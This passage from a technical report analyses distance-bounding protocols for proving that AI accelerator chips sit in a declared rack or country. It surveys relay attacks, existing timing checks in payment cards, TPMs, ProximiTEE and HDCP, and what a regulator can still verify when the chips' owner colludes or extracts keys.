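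An owner could also hide distance by speeding up the answering chip through the reference clock on its circuit board, just as they could by slowing the timing chip's clock. In the illustrative budget, the answering chip accounts for 90 of the 100 nanoseconds. Running it 10 per cent fast would save about 8 nanoseconds and raise the limit for an intact chip from 1.5 metres to 2.7. The real gain should be smaller, because part of the 90 nanoseconds is probably spent waiting for bits to arrive, which a faster clock does not shorten. The answering chip could also run the same on-chip clock check as the timing chip.

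Clulow and colleagues mention another form of overclocking, in which the attacker transmits at the highest bit rate the receiver tolerates, so the whole message arrives sooner. Receivers on fast cables typically accept deviations of only about 100 parts per million. On a 51-nanosecond block, that would save 5 picoseconds, enough to hide less than a millimetre of distance.

An analogue relay adds little delay because it only amplifies the waveform, as Staat, Jansen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Analog Physical-Layer Relay Attacks with Application to Bluetooth and Phase-Based Ranging*. A relay that decodes each message and sends it again would use up the spare time in the processing allowance. They built an analogue relay from standard radio parts and relayed Bluetooth signals over 90 metres. With the owner's phone more than 65 metres away, they unlocked a car and started its engine.

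A signal on a 106-gigabit lane is much harder to amplify cleanly than a Bluetooth signal, and it fades within a few metres of copper. But an owner could convert it to light and back without decoding it, as some optical modules for data centres do. The threshold should therefore be based on a relay that adds no delay, as the budget is.

### Replying without decoding

Most of the slack disappears if the answering chip replies almost at once, because a cheat can then save very little time. In *Realization of RF Distance Bounding* (2010), Rasmussen and Čapkun pointed out that a radio has to turn the incoming signal into bits before it can XOR them, then turn the reply back into a signal. The two conversions take about 170 nanoseconds, equivalent to 25 metres of distance.

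Their responder does not interpret the challenge before replying. It works like this.

1. The answering device commits to a string of secret bits, as in Brands and Chaum's protocol.
2. The timing device sends its challenge as a radio signal on one channel.
3. Analogue circuits in the answering device shift the signal to two other channels, one higher and one lower in frequency. The current secret bit decides which of the two copies goes back.
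4. An ordinary receiver in the answering device decodes the challenge in the background.
5. After the fast phase, the answering device signs the challenge and its secret bits. The timing device checks them against the signals it received.

The reply contains the challenge, so a distant cheat who wants to send it early has to guess the challenge. Rasmussen and Čapkun measured their prototype's delay ten times and found an average of 0.91 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Even a device with no delay could appear only about 14 centimetres closer than it is. The prototype did not include the switch that chooses between the two channels, which they expected to add very little delay. They also expected an integrated circuit to be faster, because its signal paths would be shorter.

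Ranganathan and colleagues compared this design with three other radio responders that researchers had built.

| Responder | Processing delay | Most a dishonest device could hide | Protocols it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tippenhauer's ultra-wideband system | 100 ns | 15 m | Any |
| Hancke's channel for contactless cards | 40 ns | 6 m | Hancke and Kuhn's |
| An earlier design by Ranganathan and others | 3 ns | 45 cm | Those that choose replies from registers, like Hancke and Kuhn's |
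| Rasmussen and Čapkun's reflector | 1 ns | 15 cm | Its own |

The fastest responder was also the easiest to abuse with an accomplice. The secret bits alone determine which channel carries the reply, so a dishonest device can send them to a board near the timing device, and that board can then reflect the challenges correctly. Rasmussen and Čapkun did not try to prevent this attack, known as terrorist fraud.

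In their design, Ranganathan and colleagues separated the distance measurement from the processing delay. The timing device sends a tone whose frequency rises steadily, and the answering device reflects it continuously. By the time the reflection returns, the outgoing tone has risen further, and the difference in frequency gives the travel time. The answering device adds its reply bits to the reflection in separate time slots. A dishonest device gains nothing by computing faster, because the reflection alone determines the distance. The measurement is more precise when the tone covers a wider range of frequencies. A range of 150 megahertz resolves about 1 metre, and resolving 1 centimetre would take 15 gigahertz.

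Relays can still exploit the time slots. Ranganathan and colleagues conclude that even ideal relay hardware could not shorten the measured distance if the responder's processing takes 100 nanoseconds. By their formula, this holds only if the attacker needs at least 25 nanoseconds to recognise each symbol. An attacker who needed 5 nanoseconds could shorten the measured distance by 6 metres, or by 21 metres with a dishonest responder and a reflector near the timing device.

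### What a fast reply path could look like on a chip

Rasmussen and Čapkun's idea should also work over a cable, with two return wires replacing the two radio channels, though this adaptation is untested. The answering chip would connect the incoming wire to one return wire or the other according to its secret bit, and an ordinary receiver would record the challenge for the signature. The switch needs only a few transistors, so its delay could be well below a nanosecond.

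A more conventional design would keep the XOR and place it at the edge of the chip, right behind the circuit that decides whether each incoming symbol is a 0 or a 1. The challenge and the reply would skip framing and error correction. They would also have to skip the resending of damaged messages, because a resent challenge would arrive too late and make an honest chip fail. *Predict Before Replay* (2026) lists this resending as a feature of UALink, PCIe 6.0 and similar links.

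Without error correction, a run of 128 rounds, with 256 timed bits, fails about 2.5 per cent of the time if one raw bit in 10,000 arrives wrong. The chips can repeat the run, as long as the verifier counts the failures.

Two accelerators might be able to exchange one long uncoded challenge instead of separate one-bit rounds, provided the first bit of the reply depends on the last bit of the challenge. Čapkun and Hubaux arranged this in an earlier protocol by sending the reply bits in reverse order. An attacker could still guess some of the challenge bits, but this hides very little distance on a fast link. Each guessed bit saves two bit periods, which amounts to kilometres on Clulow and colleagues' sensor radio but 3 millimetres on a 106-gigabit lane. Guessing 20 bits would succeed about once in a million attempts and hide less than 6 centimetres.

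Longer or noisier links may need a different solution, because the receiver has to combine many pulses to recover one bit. Clulow and colleagues concluded that symbols had to be short. Later work found that long symbols could also be safe if their pulses were sent in an order the attacker cannot predict. *Message Time of Arrival Codes* (Leu, Singh and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general method in which the two devices use a shared key to shape the signal, and the receiver uses the key to check that nobody has made the signal seem to arrive earlier.

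Scrambling the pulses is not enough by itself. Suppose each pulse of a bit should have the value +1, and an attacker who does not know the key sends guesses early, doubling the strength after each wrong one. Two wrong guesses followed by a right one give −1, −2 and +4, which add up to +1, so the receiver decodes the right bit. Leu and colleagues' receiver also checks how widely the pulse values vary, and values this large would stand out.

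The method protects against an outsider without the key, but a dishonest answering chip has the key and can produce a valid signal at any time, so the reply's content must still depend on the challenge. Leu and colleagues also assume that the link uses no error-correcting code. On a short copper cable, where each symbol is strong enough to read separately, a simple uncoded reply path seems better.

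### Are centimetres attainable?

A purpose-built circuit could probably bring the limit down to tens of centimetres. If the two chips are 30 centimetres apart, a reflecting reply path takes 1 nanosecond and the margin for jitter is 0.3 nanoseconds, the acceptance threshold would be 4.2 nanoseconds. If the verifier subtracts nothing for processing, the distance limit is 63 centimetres, which is 33 centimetres beyond the actual separation. About 14 of those 33 centimetres come from the speed of signals in copper, 15 from the reply path and the rest from the margin.

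The limit would fall below 10 centimetres only if the chips were almost touching. With 5 centimetres of straight wire between them, the same copper speed and a reply path that takes 0.1 nanoseconds, the limit would be about 9 centimetres. Real cables between servers are longer and less direct, and every loop of spare cable raises the limit.

On existing links, an attacker can realistically hide much more distance. The illustrative budget allows 13.5 metres without a switch and around 100 metres with one. If the reply passes through ordinary software, the attacker can hide kilometres. Even a limit of a few kilometres may be enough to check that a chip has not left the country. To check that it is still in the same hall, the verifier would need a hardware reply path. To check that it is still in the same rack, that path would also have to avoid the switch and the error-correction decoder. These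 limits do not apply to the distant chip if an accomplice holds its session bits.

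## Which timing checks have been built for wired devices and AI chips, and how well did they work?

Engineers have built timing checks for several wired devices, though apparently not for pairs of AI chips. The time limits range from about 20 nanoseconds for an experimental payment card to 7 milliseconds for home video equipment. Light could travel a few metres and back within the shorter limit, and about 1,000 kilometres and back within the longer one.

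### Payment cards

In Britain, customers pay by putting a chip card into a terminal and typing a PIN. Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, showed that thieves could relay such a payment. In their scenario, a diner puts her card into a fake terminal to pay $20 for lunch. The terminal passes the card's messages by radio to an accomplice's fake card in a real terminal at a jeweller's, so the diner's card pays for a $2,000 diamond.

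They built the relay from a $50 second-hand terminal, about $390 worth of circuit boards and a card reader, and two laptops. With the merchant's and cardholder's consent, they used it to make a real purchase in a shop. In a test with a handheld card reader, the relay still worked after they added three seconds of delay, long enough for a signal to travel to the Moon and back.

Terminals could enforce a stricter time limit, but Drimer and Murdoch explain how thieves could get round it. A card may need 100 milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation, so running it 1 per cent fast saves a millisecond, enough to hide 150 kilometres. The card also tells the terminal in which order to send the data for the final request. A thief can have the unpredictable number sent first, forward it at once and fill in the rest, which is predictable. That gains about 27 milliseconds, or 4,000 kilometres. (Drimer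 and Murdoch count one-way travel, so their distances are twice as large.)

They added a circuit that runs Hancke and Kuhn's protocol over two wires, one for data and one for a clock signal.

1. The terminal puts a challenge bit on the data wire. Five nanoseconds later, it sends a clock pulse along the other wire.
2. When the pulse reaches the card, the card reads the challenge and moves both of its registers on by one bit.
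3. The challenge selects one of the two register bits. After a short, fixed delay, the card puts that bit on the data wire.
4. The terminal reads the data wire at a fixed moment after it sent the pulse. If the reply has not arrived, the terminal reads whatever is on the wire, which is wrong in about half of all rounds.

The terminal therefore only has to read each reply at a precise time, without measuring when it arrived. It can find a card's distance by repeating the run with different reading times. Two accelerators could use the same method, and the signed report would include the shortest reading time at which all replies were correct.

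The fixed delay in step 3 keeps the card from leaking its secrets. Without it, the wire could briefly carry a bit from the register that the previous challenge had selected, and an attacker with good equipment could read the bits from both registers. Drimer and Murdoch could make the delay as short as half a nanosecond. They suggest keeping it below a nanosecond and having the terminal treat it as zero, because an attacker might shorten it by cooling the card.

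They built the circuit on a programmable chip and tested it over connections of 30 centimetres, 1 metre and 2 metres. The terminal's clock ran at 200 MHz, ticking every 5 nanoseconds. They give the resolution as 1.5 metres, the distance light travels in one tick, but the signal travels there and back, so a tick corresponds to only 75 centimetres of separation. The card's clock ran at 1.56 MHz, as slow as an ordinary card's, but this did not loosen the distance limit because the arrival of the pulse triggered the reply.

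Over the 30-centimetre connection, the terminal read the correct reply 20 nanoseconds after the pulse, but 15 nanoseconds was too early. A relay has about a one in 100 million chance of passing all 64 rounds by guessing. Drimer and Murdoch estimate that an attacker who used every known trick and sent signals at the speed of light would have to be within about 6 metres. Their estimate looks cautious, because the terminal reads the reply 25 nanoseconds after sending the challenge, and the distance formula gives 3.75 metres for that time.

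The circuit took up less than 0.5 per cent of the programmable chip and would be a negligible addition to an accelerator. The test was easier than timing two accelerators would be, because the card and the terminal were on the same chip, joined by a looped cable. Two accelerators would have separate power supplies and temperatures, and nearby traffic could disturb the signals. Rasmussen and Čapkun's later radio reflector replied in about a nanosecond, so faster electronics could tighten the limit.

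Drimer and Murdoch assumed that the merchant, the bank and the customer were honest and that the attacker could not get inside the terminal. They acknowledged that a third party has to trust the terminal to report the delay correctly, just as a remote verifier has to trust the timing chip.

### Why security chips failed as answering devices

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) gave the name "cuckoo attack" to a relay attack on remote attestation. A user who wants to check a computer before typing in a password asks its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) for a signed report on the software. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns, so the user receives a genuine signature from the wrong chip.

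Parno considered distance bounding and rejected it because TPMs at the time took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably, both for a single chip and between brands. In half a second, a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach a point 75,000 kilometres away and return, so a limit of half a second would not exclude any place on Earth.

*Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) describes an attempt to detect relays by timing a TPM's replies. A smart card challenges the TPM many times during a training phase to learn how long it normally takes. The times vary with network collisions, the card's own delays, and the load on the processor and the TPM. A relay adds the time its data link needs, so unusually slow replies may reveal it. The method can expose a slow relay, but it puts no useful limit on the TPM's distance. Puddu (2023), in *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged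 Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*, considers TPMs too slow for any practical distance bounding.

The objection applies only to protocols that time a signature, which Brands and Chaum's protocol does not do. An accelerator would need an extra circuit for the fast phase but could keep its existing signing hardware.

A direct cable to the device doesn't solve the relay problem. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* explains that messages still pass through the device's ordinary software before they reach its security hardware, and malware in that software can divert them to a distant device. The security hardware could accept challenges only through a particular port, but the attacker can plug a second challenger into that port on the distant device and replay the messages. An accelerator's owner could do the same with a port reserved for proximity tests. The relay adds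 travel time, so the cable helps only if somebody times the replies.

### ProximiTEE: a timing device on a USB port

In *ProximiTEE*, Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018) timed a program on the computer's main processor instead of a TPM. The program ran in an enclave, a protected area provided by Intel SGX. Before sending secrets to an enclave, a remote user asks for a signed report that the right program is running on a genuine Intel processor. Malicious software on the computer can redirect this request to another computer running the same program.

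The attacker gains from this even though the second enclave is also protected. According to Puddu, an attacker with physical access to the computer can measure its power use and radio emissions to extract secrets, and can keep it until someone discovers a new flaw in the processor. He says the problem arises because the factory installs the keys long before anyone knows who will own the processor, so a valid key proves that the processor is genuine but not that it belongs to a particular customer.

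Dhar and colleagues' solution is ProximiKey, a small trusted device that plugs into the computer's USB port. It acts as the timing chip, and the enclave acts as the answering chip.

1. The remote user opens an encrypted connection to the device, which has a certified key of its own.
2. The device checks the enclave's signed report, learns the enclave's public key from it and opens a second encrypted connection to the enclave.
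3. The device sends the enclave a random number. The enclave adds one and returns the result, and the device times the reply. They do this 50 times.
4. If at least 15 of the 50 replies arrive within 186 microseconds, the device tells the remote user that the enclave is on the computer it is plugged into. All further messages between the user and the enclave pass through the device.

Accepting a run in which 35 replies were too slow is reasonable because, unlike in a protocol with one-bit challenges, even one fast reply would be good evidence that the devices are close. The challenge is a long random number inside an encrypted message, so a distant attacker cannot guess the reply and send it early.

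Puddu reports about 20 million timed rounds on three computers. Replies from the local enclave took 185 microseconds on average, compared with 264 microseconds when the test relayed the challenges to a second computer over a 1-metre Ethernet cable. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the second computer had the replies ready in advance and the researchers halved the measured network delays to imitate an infinitely fast network card. With the thresholds above, Puddu calculates that a relay would pass with a probability of 3.55 × 10^-34, and that an honest computer would fail about once in 43 million attempts.

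The first figure looks far stronger than the evidence supports. It appears to treat the 50 rounds as independent, and it applies only to the relay the researchers simulated. An attacker with faster equipment would get a different distribution of times and might pass every round.

ProximiTEE does not usefully limit distance. In 186 microseconds, light can travel 28 kilometres and back. A signal crosses a metre of cable and returns in about 10 nanoseconds, so almost all of the 79 microseconds that the relay added came from network hardware and software. The device detects a relay because ordinary networking is slow, and Puddu accepts that the method fails with better networks. InfiniBand, a fast network common in data centres, can carry a message in 7 microseconds, while honest reply times over USB vary by 10 to 20 microseconds. His prototype therefore cannot reliably detect a relay to a neighbouring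 server over InfiniBand.

AI data centres have this kind of network, so an accelerator version would need faster timing hardware. Puddu suggests a programmable chip connected by PCIe, which can respond in about 1 microsecond. That would reduce the distance limit to about 150 metres, roughly the size of a large hall.

ProximiTEE's periodic checks would be useful for accelerators. After the first test, the device keeps sending about 83 challenges a second, which uses a negligible share of the USB connection's capacity. If one recent reply took 205 microseconds or longer, the device stops forwarding messages until the replies are fast again. If two did, it closes the connection. Unplugging the device therefore ends the computer's trusted status at once, without anyone notifying a central authority. For accelerators, less frequent checks might be enough. Unplugging a chip and driving it to another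 building takes at least several minutes, so a check every minute would reveal the interruption.

Frequent checks also need a very low rate of false alarms. Puddu gives the probability that an honest connection fails over ten years as 1.6 × 10^-4, but this figure seems to describe only two particular replies. He calculates it by squaring the probability that a single honest reply is too slow, so that single-reply probability must be about 1.3 per cent. At 83 challenges a second, an honest computer would produce a slow reply about once a second. A regulator who planned to check thousands of accelerators around the clock would need to measure the false alarm rate over months.

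Timing does not help against an emulator, here a program on the computer that imitates an enclave by using an attestation key leaked from another Intel processor. Dhar and colleagues propose a second design for this case. The owner starts the computer once from the USB device, which loads a small operating system without network functions. This system starts an enclave and gives it a secret that only the same processor can later decrypt. The owner presses a button on the device to confirm that the start-up is real. From then on, that enclave can attest other enclaves on the same processor, and leaked keys from other processors no longer help an attacker.

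Both designs assume that the attacker controls the computer's software but cannot physically reach the computer or its USB device. The designs protect the owner, who presses the button. In a data centre that a regulator distrusts, an inspector would have to take the owner's place, and the owner could still tamper with the equipment after the inspector left.

### Video equipment

Some consumer devices already check that they are close to each other. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts films sent from a player to a screen, and version 2 includes a *locality check*. According to *Reposted* (2012), a cryptanalysis of the system, this check is meant to ensure that the two devices are physically close. Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) sets out the rules.

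The player and the screen first agree on a shared key. The player then sends the screen a 64-bit random number, and the screen returns a keyed hash of it. If the correct reply takes longer than 7 milliseconds, the check fails. The player may try up to 1,024 times with a new number each time.

Light can travel about 1,050 kilometres and back in 7 milliseconds, so the check stops somebody from streaming a protected film to a screen on another continent, but not to one in the next city over a good connection. Allowing 1,024 attempts makes the check weaker against an ordinary internet relay, whose delay varies, because only one reply has to arrive in time. The extra attempts don't weaken the speed-of-light limit, because an attacker has practically no chance of guessing a 64-bit number or its keyed hash.

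Some devices use a version that takes the hash calculation out of the timed part.

1. The player sends its random number, and both devices calculate the keyed hash.
2. The screen announces that it is ready.
3. The player sends half of the hash and starts its timer.
4. The screen checks this half against its own and returns the other half.

This helps slow screens pass, and it is the same idea as putting the cryptography before the fast phase. But because the screen has the complete reply before the timer starts, a screen with altered software could send it early, without waiting for the player's half, and seem closer than it is. The check relies on licensed manufacturers to build screens that wait. A check between two accelerators could not rely on both chips waiting if the owner had altered the firmware of one of them.

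Microsoft's *Proximity Detection* sets the same limit of 7 milliseconds for another protocol and also limits how many routers a challenge can cross. The sender sets a counter in each challenge so that the network discards it after a few routers. An owner who controls a router could reset the counter, so the router limit guards against ordinary users more than against determined ones.

### AI chips and the internet

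Governments that restrict chip exports want to know which country a chip is in, so they can tolerate far larger errors than a rack test can. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that exported AI chips answer challenges from trusted landmark servers in known places. The chip would sign its reply with its device key, and the delay would set an upper limit on how far it could be from the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification on advanced chips before export, with a deadline of 180 days after the bill becomes law.

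Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. The software relies partly on the delay of messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. It can help an honest operator answer questions about its chips, but a smuggler can decline to install it.

In such a system, a chip can sign its reply during the timed exchange. If signing takes 1 millisecond, it adds 150 kilometres to the distance limit. That may not matter for a data centre in the middle of the United States, but it does near a border. Johor, in Malaysia, is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a 150-kilometre limit around a server in Singapore could not show which side of the strait a chip was on. The 79-kilometre limit that Alpay and Alpay obtained for a rented B200 would also be too wide.

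The landmark method and a proximity test use the same formula, but at very different scales. Alpay and Alpay's fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, about 190,000 times as long as the 4.2-nanosecond threshold for two neighbouring chips in the reflecting design described earlier. If a software delay varies by 1 microsecond, the landmark limit moves by 150 metres. That error is negligible when locating a device on a map, but in a rack test it would be hundreds of times the distance between the chips. A successful location check over the internet therefore gives no reason to expect the same hardware and software to be able to show that two accelerators share a rack.

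The two methods could still work together, because a landmark could locate the anchor and the other chips could then prove they are close to it. If the landmark limit is 79 kilometres and the local limit is 10 metres, every chip that passes is within 79.01 kilometres of the landmark, so the local tests add almost nothing to the error.

The table compares the systems. The distances assume that signals travel at the speed of light in vacuum and that the checker subtracts no processing time.

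| System | Medium | Time scale | Resulting distance | Attacker considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drimer and Murdoch's payment card circuit | Wires of 0.3 to 2 m, with both ends on one chip | 25 ns from challenge to reading the reply | 3.75 m; about 6 m by their own estimate | Thief who relays an honest card's messages |
| ProximiTEE (Dhar and colleagues) | USB 3.0 | 186 microseconds | 28 km | Malicious software on the computer, without physical access |
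| Alpay and Alpay's test of a rented GPU | Public internet | 0.79 ms | 118 km; 79 km at their assumed signal speed | Provider that misstates a GPU's location and uses the public network |
| HDCP 2 locality check (Digital Content Protection LLC) | Video connection | 7 ms | 1,050 km | User who forwards a film to a distant screen; licensed devices follow the rules |
| Timing a TPM's signature, which Parno rejected | Computer's internal connections | 0.5 s or more | 75,000 km or more | Malware that forwards requests to a distant TPM |

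## What can still be proved when the owner of the chips colludes?

The odds researchers give for distance-bounding protocols hold only if the timing device is honest. *Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware* (Kılınç and Vaudenay, 2018) describes the standard model, in which the answering device may cheat but the timing device never does. A bank can accept that assumption because it controls the payment terminal, but a regulator looking for missing accelerators cannot, because the timing chip sits in the owner's rack and the regulator receives only a number signed by the chip.

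Cloud computers' attestation reports do not show location either, so *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) proposes that data-centre operators vouch for their own machines, for example by signing a statement that a given processor belongs to their fleet. The paper acknowledges that a colluding operator could take such a machine out of the building, and that it would go on producing valid evidence until the statement expired or the operator updated its records. *TEE Anchor* (2026), another defence against relayed attestation, assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's own machines, but the owner of an AI data centre always can.

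What a remote verifier can still conclude depends on how far the owner has broken into the chips. The owner may control only the equipment around them, or may also be able to read the secrets for a single test. With more effort, the owner may have extracted the device key of the answering chip or the timing chip.

### Both chips intact

Suppose both chips run the protocol correctly and keep their secrets. The owner still controls the cables, the switches, the power supply, the reference clock, the host computers and the network that carries the reports, but cannot use them to change what the chips sign. The owner also has almost no chance of guessing 128 replies in advance, so the only fraud left is relaying messages to a distant chip that answers them.

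Any relay has to fit within the slack. In the illustrative budget, this means an intact chip must be within 1.5 metres, or around 92 metres with a switch in the path. Tampering with the clocks would loosen these limits somewhat. The owner can block a test or withhold a report, but the verifier can count either as a failure.

A regulator can rely on a report from two intact chips without trusting anyone in the building. However, the report does not show whether the chips are intact, because anyone who has extracted a device key can use it to sign a flawless attestation report. The regulator's confidence that the chips are intact has to come from the design of the hardware or from an inspection.

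### Keys safe, session bits exposed

An owner who cannot extract a device key may still be able to extract the secret bits that a distant chip uses for one test. Whether the test still proves that the chips are close then depends on the protocol and on which parts of it the owner can access.

An owner who can only question the distant chip early is more likely to defeat Hancke and Kuhn's protocol than Brands and Chaum's, but over 128 rounds both are safe enough. If altered firmware can read the session bits, both protocols fail, because a board beside the timing chip can use those bits to answer every challenge. The distant chip then appears to be nearby, even though its device key never left it.

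Kılınç and Vaudenay asked how much of the protocol has to stay out of the owner's reach. Their *secure hardware model* splits the answering device into a sealed component and everything else. The sealed component stores the key, always follows its program and communicates only with the person who holds it. That person can alter the rest of the device at will. An attack succeeds if the timing device accepts a run in a device's name while that device's sealed component is not nearby. This one definition covers all four frauds.

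The main theorem reduces this problem to a simpler one. A protocol is secure against terrorist fraud in the new model exactly when the sealed component, answering on its own, is secure against an outsider who gets between it and the timing device. Everything outside the sealed component works without a secret, so an outsider could do the same work. An owner who holds the distant device therefore has no advantage over that outsider.

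The theorem gives a practical test for a chip design, which is to take away everything outside the sealed part and check whether a stranger could cheat with what is left. Hiding the key is necessary but not sufficient, as Kılınç and Vaudenay put it. If a chip maker keeps the device key in a security processor but lets ordinary firmware draw the secret bits and answer the challenges, the security processor will sign any list it is given. A stranger could then draw the secret bits, answer the timing chip on time and have the distant security processor sign the result.

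For Brands and Chaum's protocol, the sealed circuit would have to do the following work itself:

- draw the secret bits and make the commitment;
- answer the challenges;
- record which challenges arrived;
- open the commitment and sign the record.

Firmware can still carry or encrypt the slow messages, because the proof doesn't depend on that work. A cheating owner would then have a (1/2)^n chance of success over n rounds. The distance limit should also improve, because only the genuine circuit can produce a reply. An owner with altered firmware would be limited to the 1.5 metres that a relay allows, rather than the 13.5 metres that a faster device allows.

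### A protocol designed for sealed hardware

Once the hardware is sealed, a protocol only has to resist an outsider in the middle, so it can be simpler. Kılınç and Vaudenay describe one such protocol for two devices that share a key.

1. The devices exchange fresh random numbers.
2. Each device feeds the key and both numbers into a keyed function. The first half of the output is the list of challenges for this run, and the second half is the list of replies.
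3. In each round, the timing device sends the next challenge on the list. The sealed component compares it with its own list. If they match, it sends the next reply. If they differ, it abandons the run.
4. The timing device checks the replies and their times.

The component stops at the first wrong challenge, so an attacker who questions it early soon gets no more answers. Kılınç and Vaudenay put the attacker's chance of success at 3/2^(n+1), one and a half times the chance of guessing every reply.

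That figure seems too low. For two rounds it gives 3/8. But suppose an attacker sends the distant component an invented first challenge before the test begins. Half the time it is wrong, and the attacker has to guess both replies, which works one time in four. Otherwise the attacker learns the first reply and tries an invented second challenge. That works half the time, and if it fails, the attacker can still guess the last reply, so this branch succeeds three times in four. Overall the chance is

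1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2

For n rounds, the same strategy succeeds with probability (n + 2)/2^(n+1). Over 20 rounds that is about one in 95,000, whereas the published formula gives one in 700,000. Over 128 rounds it is about one in 5 × 10^36, so the error in the formula has no practical effect if the chips use that many rounds.

The same paper has a public-key version, in which the timing device picks all the challenges and replies and encrypts them for the sealed component. The timing chip then needs no copy of the answering chip's key. But the answering chip signs nothing, so a remote verifier would have only the timing chip's report as evidence that the run took place. Brands and Chaum's protocol suits a remote verifier better because it produces a signature from each chip.

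Anticipating the objection that real hardware is never perfectly sealed, Kılınç and Vaudenay argue that it is more reasonable to rely on a component that takes very expensive equipment to break than on an attacker's unwillingness to share a secret. They add that their protocols would still stop outsiders if the hardware failed. That reassures an honest cardholder, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner of the chips.

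Their model also assumes that the timing device is honest. To apply it in a data centre, a chip maker would have to seal the timing chip's random number generator, timer and signing circuit as well. The owner would then be an outsider at both ends, so the only remaining attack would be a relay. This step extends their result, and nobody appears to have proved it.

### The answering chip's key extracted

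If the owner extracts the answering chip's device key, sealed circuits no longer help. The owner can load the key into an emulator and put the emulator in the chip's slot, where it will pass every time.

No protocol can detect an emulator that has the genuine chip's key. The timing chip receives only a series of bits, each at a certain time. The genuine chip computes those bits from the challenges, its key and some random numbers, and the emulator can do the same computation at least as fast. Any rule that accepts the genuine chip therefore also accepts an emulator in the same place, even with more rounds or a better timer. Kılınç and Vaudenay call handing over the key the trivial attack, and conclude that without secure hardware no protocol can fully resist terrorist fraud.

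A passed test then shows only that some device with the key is within 13.5 metres, under the illustrative budget. The accelerator can be in another country, doing useful work without identifying itself. One programmable chip might emulate the replies of a hundred or more missing accelerators, because Drimer and Murdoch's answering circuit took up less than half a per cent of such a chip.

Physical attacks have already recovered attestation keys from commercial processors. According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, the manufacturers treat attackers with physical access as out of scope, in effect because they expect the machines to be in a trustworthy data centre.

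### Why losing the key does not deter an owner

Protocols such as Swiss-Knife tie the session bits to the long-term key, so a cheat who gives an accomplice both registers of session bits also gives away the key. *A Terrorist-fraud Resistant and Extractor-free Anonymous Distance-bounding Protocol* (2017) states that such designs assume rational cheats want to protect their keys even from their accomplices. In the protocol it proposes, the accomplice can instead reuse the information that the distant device sent to impersonate it freely afterwards, which should also deter a rational cheat from helping.

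This makes sense for a season ticket, because a passenger who helps a friend through the gate would give the friend a permanent copy of the ticket, which the friend might sell. In a data centre, the accomplice is a circuit board that belongs to the owner, so the owner need not worry that it will misuse a copy. A board that can impersonate the missing chip permanently is also more useful to the owner than one that needs the chip's help for every test, because it lets the chip go offline.

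For two accelerators with one owner, tying the session bits to the key is either unnecessary or harmful. If the registers never leave a sealed circuit, the owner has no session bits to share, so no deterrent is needed. If altered firmware can read the session bits but not the device key, the tie helps the owner. With Brands and Chaum's protocol, bits stolen in one run are useless in the next, but with Swiss-Knife they reveal the long-term key. A fault that exposed one session at a time would then let the owner clone the chip without a physical attack.

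Published proofs of resistance to terrorist fraud do not cover an owner who copies the whole key to a board, because their definitions exclude that kind of help. The definition in *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026), for example, allows only help that is useful in the current session and does not let an accomplice authenticate alone later. Kılınç and Vaudenay list three public-key protocols that resist this weaker form of terrorist fraud as well as the other three frauds, and a regulator could easily mistake that for protection against collusion.

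The extra protection can also weaken a protocol against other attacks. Kılınç and Vaudenay report that Marc Fischlin and Cristina Onete adapted Swiss-Knife to satisfy a stricter definition of terrorist fraud, and that a later analysis found the adapted protocol weaker against mafia fraud. Mafia fraud includes the relay of an intact chip, the one attack that timing can stop.

### The timing chip's key extracted

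An owner who has the timing chip's key can sign any reply time they choose. If the answering chip is intact but 10,000 kilometres away, the owner can run a program that impersonates the timing chip over the internet.

1. The program collects the distant chip's commitment.
2. It sends all 128 challenges in quick succession, without waiting for the replies.
3. It collects the replies, the opened commitment and the distant chip's signature.
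4. It writes 26 nanoseconds into the report as the longest round-trip time and signs with the extracted key.

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres and back, and the exchange needs only a few such trips, so the report could reach the verifier in about a second, well within a deadline of a few seconds. Both signatures are valid, the replies are correct, and the verifier cannot recompute the time.

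Having the answering chip time the exchange as well does not solve the problem. The owner can put an emulator with the timing chip's key next to the answering chip, 10,000 kilometres from the declared hall. The answering chip, which is intact, then correctly measures a short time and signs it. The verifier believes that the timing chip is in the declared hall, so it wrongly concludes that the answering chip is there too.

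An anchor is a chip whose position the verifier has established independently. An owner who has an anchor's key can fake the location of every accelerator that has to prove it is close to that anchor, whereas an answering chip's key lets the owner fake the location of only one accelerator.

In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol that makes no assumptions about the inner workings of its quantum equipment. Even this protocol requires trust in the ordinary devices that record the results and measure times and distances.

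### Could more anchors replace the keys?

If device keys are unreliable, a verifier might try to do without them by placing several trusted anchors around a rack and having each one time the same device. A device that answered every anchor on time would seemingly have to be at the one spot that fits all the measurements.

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that timing replies cannot establish a device's location if the device has no secret that its accomplices lack, because several colluding devices can always imitate one device at the claimed spot, even if none of them is there.

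Suppose two anchors are 30 metres apart, and the owner claims that a chip is halfway between them. The owner instead puts two boards on the line between the anchors, each 3 metres from the claimed spot. Both anchors send their challenges at the same moment, and a correct reply requires both challenges. The table ignores processing time and assumes signals travel at the speed of light.

| Time | Honest chip at the claimed spot | Two colluding boards |
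|---|---|---|
| 0 ns | Both anchors send their challenges | Both anchors send their challenges |
| 40 ns | | Each board receives the nearer anchor's challenge and sends a copy to the other board |
| 50 ns | The chip receives both challenges and replies to both anchors | |
| 60 ns | | Each board now has both challenges and replies to its nearer anchor |
| 100 ns | The replies reach the anchors | The replies reach the anchors |

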